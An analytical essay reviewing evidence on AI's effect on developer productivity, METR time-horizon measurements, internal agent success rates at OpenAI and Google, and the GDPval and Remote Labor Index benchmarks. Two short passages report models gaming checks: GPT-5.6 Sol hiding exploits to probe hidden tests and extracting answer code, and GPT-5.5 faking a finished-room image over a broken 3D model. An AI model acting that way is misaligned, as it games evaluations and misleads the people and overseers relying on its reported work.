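Even a patch that needs work could save a developer time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR in a randomized trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

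The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, most of which took two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded how long they took to finish each task, including any changes a reviewer requested.

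For example, one stdlib-js developer wanted to fix a sentence-splitting function that counted every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a new sentence. The developer expected to need an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

The researchers measured the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

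Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer with AI than without it. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the researchers used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts of task times correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

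Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliability, and its failure to use knowledge that the developers had never written down. The last resembles the problem of a vague request, except that the developer has the missing information and could have included it. Explaining a small fix may take an expert on the project as long as making it. The researchers warn against relying on any single factor, because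 the trial was too small to separate their effects.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

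| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would forbid it for half of their tasks. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

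A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI saves five minutes on each of five tasks and 40 minutes on each of the others, for a total saving of 37.5%. If the developer submits only the five tasks with the smaller savings, the trial finds a saving of about 8%. Random assignment cannot correct this because it applies only to tasks in the study. The absence of the most enthusiastic AI users has the same effect.

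The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Some did different amounts of documentation and testing depending on whether they could use AI, so the work was not always comparable. Others ran an agent in the background while doing something unrelated, and could not say how long the task had taken.

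There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who now depend on AI are slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. If so, a trial would overstate how much time AI saves compared with working before AI, but its result would still be the relevant number for a company deciding whether to take the tools away now.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. Over the whole sample, AI saved 6% of developers' time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. If half of all tasks and developers were missing and had savings this high, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favor a large effect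 and does not present 20% as a best guess.

The first trial's result also calls for caution. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyzes it, assuming that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, a repeat with the same AI tools could have found anything from a 55% reduction in time to a 193% increase. The change from +19% to −18% among returning developers therefore need not reflect better models, although METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026.

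### Later evidence on developers' output

METR's next trial avoided the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because no group worked without AI, the result does not show how much either model helps compared with working by hand. The task also had a clear target that a computer could measure, so it was closer to a benchmark than to the work developers had chosen for themselves in the earlier trials.

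In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is this large, and developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged even the direction of AI's effect.

Records of finished work are more useful than impressions. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) compared Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 with engineers who used neither. The adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted through the four months of the study. The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. Counting merged pull requests also favors people who split their work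 into small pieces, and Microsoft sells one of the two tools.

One senior engineer there told the researchers that coding assignments often took five to ten prompts to clarify, plus several more to report errors. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer considered this worthwhile because they could do other work in the meantime. A trial that timed a single task from start to finish might have recorded a slowdown.

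More code also means more to review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies and found that agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. As a result, companies' output grew by less than their coding productivity. Awan found faster reviews in public projects, so the delay may depend on whether a company requires thorough reviews. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites similar data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than the individual gains.

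### What a slowdown says about benchmarks

In early 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's study, the best agents could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. Becker and colleagues describe the slowdown as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. But both results can be correct, because SWE-bench Verified measures whether agents can solve tasks alone, while the study measured how AI affected the time developers took.

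Suppose that prompting an agent and checking its patch takes r minutes, that the patch is good enough with probability q, and that the developer otherwise does the whole task by hand in T minutes. The expected time with AI is

r + (1 − q)T,

which is less than T only if q is greater than r/T. With r = 30 and q = 0.4, an expert who could do the task in 60 minutes takes 66 on average with AI. A newcomer who would need 120 minutes takes 102. The same agent, with the same success rate, costs the expert time and saves the newcomer some. The developers in the 2025 trial were experts in their own code, and the researchers note that their result is compatible with large savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

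In this calculation, q is the chance that the developer can use the patch, and a benchmark score is a poor substitute for it. METR's August 2025 study gave an agent 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The agent passed the tests on 38% of them, not far below the 50% that METR's other benchmarks implied for tasks of about an hour. The benchmarks therefore predicted fairly well how often the agent would pass tests. But none of the patches METR examined was ready to merge, so if only a patch that is ready to merge counts as usable, q was close to zero.

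The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a developer can repair a flawed patch instead of starting again. METR estimates that the average repair took 42 minutes on tasks that took 78 minutes by hand. That leaves 36 minutes for prompting, waiting and checking before using AI takes longer than working by hand. Whether a developer stays within that limit depends partly on how much of the project's unwritten knowledge they have to put in the prompt, which neither test scores nor maintainers' verdicts on finished patches measure.

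## Task length on benchmarks and in daily work at AI companies

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete alone with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks that its own researchers hand to agents, and the writer Ramez Naam calculated that the horizon on benchmarks was 133 times as long as the horizon on those tasks. The gap is real, but much of the ratio's size comes from how Naam and the two organizations measured the horizons.

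### From human hours to a horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea that the length of a task should predict whether an AI agent can do it. METR's researchers had noticed that agents seemed to struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the test that METR used until the middle of 2026. That version has 228 software tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, so the tasks are well specified.

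Usually, about four software engineers make timed attempts at each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human results and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

Each AI agent then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. With p for the chance of success and t for the human time, the curve is

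ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Solving for t at p = 50% and at p = 80% gives the two horizons that METR publishes:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β) and t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.39/β).

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, one working week, and β is 0.6. Both numbers are for illustration. The curve then gives these chances of success:

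| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon here is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and it would be an even smaller fraction if the curve were flatter. A horizon therefore means little unless the success rate is also given.

The curve describes the results without explaining them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same method to math and programming problems and calls the logistic form a convenience. It also warns that the resulting horizons depend on which tasks and human baseline are chosen, so they are not fixed properties of the model.

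An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours probably solves some 40-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than solving each about half the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if task length alone determined the probability of success and attempts were independent. A user with a particular task therefore can't tell from its length alone which group it belongs to.

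### Sixteen kinds of messiness

In the paper behind the 2025 announcement, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR tested whether real-world complications make tasks harder than their length suggests. They listed 16 "messiness" factors, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, irreversible mistakes, scarce resources, and no supplied way to check the work. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply.

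METR's own tasks were fairly clean. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks. Relative to what a task's length predicted, their success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point on the messiness score. But success rose at a similar rate in the messier and cleaner groups of tasks, so in 2025 messiness seemed to delay progress without stopping it. The evidence for this is good for messiness scores up to 8, the highest in the sample, but extending it to messier work is only a guess.

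Messiness is broader than vagueness, since a task can have complete instructions and still take place in an environment that changes every minute. The two overlap because an agent with no supplied way to check its work has to decide for itself what a good result is. METR (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

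### Statistical criticism of the chart

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, and did not require the relation between time and difficulty to be a straight line.

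The line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's version predicts success on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. It mostly changes the estimates for systems from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so recent horizon estimates on METR's tasks change little. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

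It matters more for tasks outside that set. The longest task in the set takes a person about 30 hours, and nothing guarantees that the relation between length and success stays linear beyond that. Length also predicts success less well in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which length was only weakly related to success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also assume, without testing it, that METR's tasks represent real ones.

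Errors in METR's human completion times are another concern. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the analysis with those errors included. The time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting the engineers who gave up or failed, whom METR leaves out of the average, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

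Cheating can also distort a horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. A colleague's vague request has no hidden tests to exploit, so a horizon that counts cheating as success would overstate how well the model can handle such a request.

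### METR's update of November 2026

METR replaced the old chart on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new results. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks.

The length of tasks that AI models can finish has continued to grow for tasks with checkable answers. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length, or time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year. By comparison, the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee.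 The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

METR also included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks:

- Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR researchers rated the designs. The researchers did not consider a single one useful.
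- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did so less well than people.

The first task is close to a vague request at work. The agent is asked for a useful test and has to work out what this group of researchers would find useful, what they already have and what would count as a flaw. No program can grade the answer. The raters were METR's own staff, who hold high standards in their specialty, so a zero here doesn't mean the designs were worthless to everybody. The second task also tests judgment, but the request is complete. It may be related to *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, a test of conceptual reasoning that METR (2026) had used on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

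A likely reason for the difference is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats what earned a reward, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers immediately. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore the easiest to train on, which would widen the gap between benchmarks and other work even if no test questions had appeared in the training data.

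### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published figures from its own research staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents working without human intervention finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The average combines kinds of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, at the extremes, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. This may be partly because a training run produces measurements and error messages that an agent can compare with expectations.

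An earlier OpenAI post from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company had measured success up to July. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts sessions into categories, judged whether each task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would take, not a measured time like those from METR's engineers. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

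That last step probably makes the agents look better than they are. When a request is vague, the records often don't show whether the person got what they wanted, so those tasks are more likely to be excluded. The published rates would then mainly cover the researchers' better-defined tasks.

Between January and July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do "well-defined" tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under a person's direction. This achievement is compatible with the 46% figure because that figure covers whatever researchers chose to delegate and counts only unaided work.

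Researchers evidently find the agents useful anyway. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day.

### Google's figures

According to Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced in October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Decrypt reported these figures in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

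The remaining 12% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 46%, because Google counted code changes of every size, while OpenAI's figure covers research tasks of one length. A change that reaches production also has to meet the standards of the people who maintain the code, as in METR's study of maintainers. "Steering" can mean anything from one sentence of clarification to a complete redesign. The 12% does show that complete delegation was the exception at a company with some of the best models in the world and engineers who know how to use them.

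### A ratio of 133

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' data with METR's chart. It puts the benchmark horizon of the best model on September 1 at 26.7 hours with 80% success. This is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI's staff tasks and 177 times the one for Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

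Naam attributes the gap to the machine-graded tasks in benchmarks, which are tidier than real work. METR's messiness results suggest this could explain much of it. The illustrative curve above, with a horizon of one working week, gives a 90% chance of success on a three-hour task. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on tasks of about that length, 44 points lower. If each messiness factor lowers the success rate by 8 points, five or six more factors than the average METR task has would explain the whole difference. The researchers' tasks would then score about 9 out of 16 for messiness, the low end of METR's range for writing a good paper. This calculation extrapolates a 2025 estimate beyond the tasks it came from, so it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

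The 133-fold difference in task length looks less dramatic when expressed in success rates. On a 12-minute task, the illustrative curve predicts 99% success, while OpenAI's agents reach 80% by Naam's estimate. That 19-point drop is still serious for anyone who relies on the agent. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate difference in success rate corresponds to a very large difference in task length.

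The 80% threshold adds to this. If Naam's 12 minutes and OpenAI's 46% use the same definition of success, a logistic curve through both points has a slope of about 0.4 and crosses 50% at a little over two hours. A working week is about 19 times as long as that, whereas the two 80% horizons differ by a factor of 40. That slope is flatter than the one on METR's benchmark, so a task's length predicts the agent's success less well in OpenAI's daily work, and something other than length must matter more there.

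### Horizons inferred from an index

Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the relation between that index and METR's horizons, rather than from running a model on METR's tasks. The first objection Naam lists is that the index may not be the ideal measure.

The relation is close where both measures exist. Nguyen and Fithian calculated a general ability score from METR's data without tying it to human time, and after rescaling, it matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. But that score and the horizons came from the same tasks, whereas Epoch AI's index draws on many other benchmarks. An inferred 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is also near the upper end of the range that the old METR tasks covered, and the corresponding 50% horizon would be far above that range.

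Choosing the best model from any company made a bigger difference to the ratio. OpenAI's staff mostly use OpenAI's models, and a rival's model may have been ahead on September 1. When Naam compared the companies' data with estimates for matching models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, about a quarter of the headline ratio. Given the internal horizons above, these ratios imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

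The ratio of 33 is better supported, because an estimate that doesn't use the index gives a similar result. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's new tasks, the illustrative slope gives an 80% horizon of eight hours, which is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

Naam also considers that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders cannot check this. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that a better model would close the gap. Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met its standard for an employee.

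### Harder work for better agents

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and daily work is growing, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete internally with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But the slower growth may partly reflect harder tasks, since researchers hand over more difficult work as agents improve. OpenAI wrote in September that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this change, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

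Udinmwen's highest and lowest success rates show how large the effect could be. Suppose researchers delegate only training-run checks, with 79% success, and complex inference coding, with 25%. If checks make up 60% of the tasks, overall success is 57%. If their share falls to 40%, overall success falls to 47%, even though the agents haven't changed. These shares are invented, and task selection can also raise the success rate, because researchers keep back tasks that they expect an agent to ruin. OpenAI noted that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents produced.

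The figures for two-to-four-hour tasks also don't fit the claim of slow progress. With a log-odds slope of 0.6, a rise from 23% to 46% corresponds to a horizon 3.4 times as long. If that rise took the seven months from March to October, the horizon doubled about every four months. OpenAI's flatter slope would imply even faster growth. Both estimates are close to METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, and they are consistent with its 2025 finding that success improved about as quickly on messy tasks as on clean ones.

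Agents can improve quickly on three-hour tasks while their 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, barely increases. This would happen if agents fail some short tasks for reasons that greater capability cannot fix.

### Tasks that nobody could finish

Naam's last objection concerns impossible tasks. METR tries to make sure its tasks can be solved, and people have solved most of them. But a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there or to make an idea work that never could. A request can also be impossible as asked because it leaves out a detail only the researcher knows.

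Even a modest share of such tasks would shrink the 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length always fail, an agent must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, this cuts the 80% horizon by four-fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% always fail, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

Impossible tasks could thus account for a good part of the ratio of 33, and for the slow growth that Naam found. Nobody has published how many there are. Some still belong in the comparison, because the agent could have asked for the missing detail. If the bug does not exist and the agent says so, a fair classifier would count that as a success.

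### Whose hours, and whose success

METR and OpenAI also define an hour of work differently. METR times engineers who are new to the task, while OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take, which may mean a colleague who already knows the code. On issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better.

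If OpenAI's time estimates are for an insider, a task it estimates at 12 minutes might take one to three and a half hours by METR's measure. This alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. The correction is uncertain because the contractor comparison covered only a few issues, and the OpenAI classifier's estimates may be for an outsider. We also can't multiply it by the correction for impossible tasks as though both were known, because together they could eliminate the whole gap even though researchers still see failures every day.

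METR and OpenAI also define success differently. In METR's tests, nobody helps the agent, and an attempt succeeds if a program accepts the final result. OpenAI's 46% also excludes help, but its researchers had no reason to write instructions that would work without it. Adding a detail while the agent works counts as an intervention, even if it takes ten seconds and was planned.

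## Professional assignments and paid freelance projects

Software and AI research are a small part of paid work, and two benchmarks from 2025 cover much more of it. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on assignments written by professionals such as nurses, lawyers and sales managers. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests them on whole projects that freelancers had already completed. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on RLI. Both benchmarks supply a complete brief, so vague requests explain little of that difference.

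### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total pay among those that people do mostly on a computer. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 assignments based on their own work, each of which takes a professional about seven hours on average.

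Each assignment includes a written request, a professional's finished result, and usually some reference files. In an example on the *GDPval* conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for booking temporary homes for incoming members. The brief specifies which file contains the steps, which contains the screenshots, who will use the procedure, and the required format, a branded PDF that works in print and on screen.

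For 220 of the assignments, experts in the same occupation compared the model's result with the professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judged its result at least as good as the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original study, at 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, including 14 percentage points from ties.

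Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the assignments where GPT-5's work had lost. They rated about 29% of the model's results as bad or catastrophic, and preferred another 23% to the professional's. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, which compares models with one another rather than with professionals' work. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by more than 100 Elo points on the test's second version. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. A buyer can use this result to choose between the two models, but not to predict how often either would match a professional.

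### GDPval with shorter briefs

Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on assignments after removing details from the briefs, such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The shortened briefs averaged 42% of the original length. Human experts graded the model's work.

GPT-5 did worse with the short briefs and struggled particularly to work out the missing context. The underlying assignments were the same, so this experiment is better evidence about missing context than any comparison between GDPval and another benchmark. However, it tested only one model, from 2025, which couldn't ask anyone for clarification. The researchers also used an earlier version of the 220 assignments, so the results can't be compared with GPT-5's main score.

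The three kinds of missing detail probably don't matter equally. If the golf club's brief had asked only for a booking procedure, an agent could have found the steps and screenshots in the files, and a good concierge would know how to organize the document. But neither the files nor general experience would necessarily reveal that the club wanted to print it. The experiment removed all these details together, so it can't show which ones GPT-5 needed.

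It also doesn't show that GPT-5 handles missing context worse than people do. The published description doesn't mention any professionals working from the short briefs, and professionals might have done worse with them too. In an office, they could have asked a colleague for the missing context.

Some evidence suggests that the full briefs are realistic. The experts who graded the work rated 89% of them as well specified, meaning about as detailed as they would expect in practice. They rated 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. But someone who considers a detailed brief normal may still get many two-line emails from a manager. Patwardhan and colleagues list the precise briefs as a limitation, because finding out what a task involves often takes effort in real life.

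Writing a complete brief also takes time, which can cancel out the benefit of using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time a professional would need to try a model once, check the result and do the job by hand if it isn't good enough. The average assignment takes 404 minutes by hand, and checking takes 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

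where the 4.5 minutes is the model's own working time. This saves 44 minutes, but the estimate doesn't include writing the brief. If the model needs 45 minutes more explanation than the professional would have needed, the saving disappears. With a success rate of 74% and the same checking time, the saving would be about three hours, which leaves much more time for explaining the job.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

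In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) began with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They excluded categories that involve physical labor, such as local photography, and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. They also excluded work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. Most of the projects came from freelancers, who received an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After several rounds of review, 240 projects from 23 categories remained. On average, each had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633, although half had cost $200 or less.

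Each RLI project consists of a brief, the input files and the finished work, all supplied by the professional who did the job. The researchers asked for anything missing and removed projects that required interaction with other people. RLI uses real jobs, but the researchers filled in or discarded the incomplete ones, as was done for the SWE-bench tests.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. To pass, the AI's work has to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

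Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with a checklist for each project. They found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. For similar reasons, open-source maintainers rejected code that passed its tests. So RLI does leave unstated how good the work has to be.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because they rejected nearly all the work. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

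### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best agent in the original study, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 reached 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates a large improvement to July 2026. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's rate is based on 38 automated projects, so chance could have moved it by almost 5 percentage points in either direction.

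Better test conditions account for some of the increase. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents tested had one hour per project and little relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their maximum budget as $30. The agents in the 2026 update had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also revised their work after a second agent reviewed it as a demanding client would. More time and software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had both and scored only 3.75%.

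Fable 5's work often looks good until someone examines it closely. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier AI models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety presents this ring, an animated advertisement and a set of floor plans as examples of progress, but says a client would not have accepted any of the three.

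Such flaws are also hard for an automated grader to catch. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it on earlier models, where its results matched the human average of 3.3%. On newer models, it was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 faked the picture of the finished room with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. A grader would notice this only by opening the model in the right program. The automated grader still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but its percentages would have led a company to expect two to three times as many acceptable projects as it would get.

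### Why the scores differ so much

The gap persists when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest effort setting, while Scale Labs lists it at 2.5% on RLI at medium effort. More effort might have raised the RLI score somewhat, but it could hardly have closed such a large gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
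| Source of the tasks | Professionals wrote them, based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had completed |
| Information supplied | Complete brief and files | Complete brief and files |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, graphics and audio |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work, in an expert's blind comparison | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
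| Best score in the original study (October 2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Vagueness can explain only some of the failures on RLI. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the original AI submissions and incomplete work in 35.7%. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had clearly asked for eight minutes. Poor quality was the most common problem, at 45.6%, and it is harder to tell whether vagueness was the cause. Clients rarely write down how good a drawing has to be, but many of the poor-quality drawings were childlike arrangements of basic shapes that no client would have wanted.

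Project length doesn't explain much of the gap either. RLI projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval assignments, and models did worse on the longer GDPval assignments. But within RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, and it concluded that METR's time-horizon method doesn't work for this range of tasks. The three models in the update had only 73 successes in total, so length could still have a moderate effect. If it were the main cause of the gap, though, models should have done much better on the shorter RLI projects.

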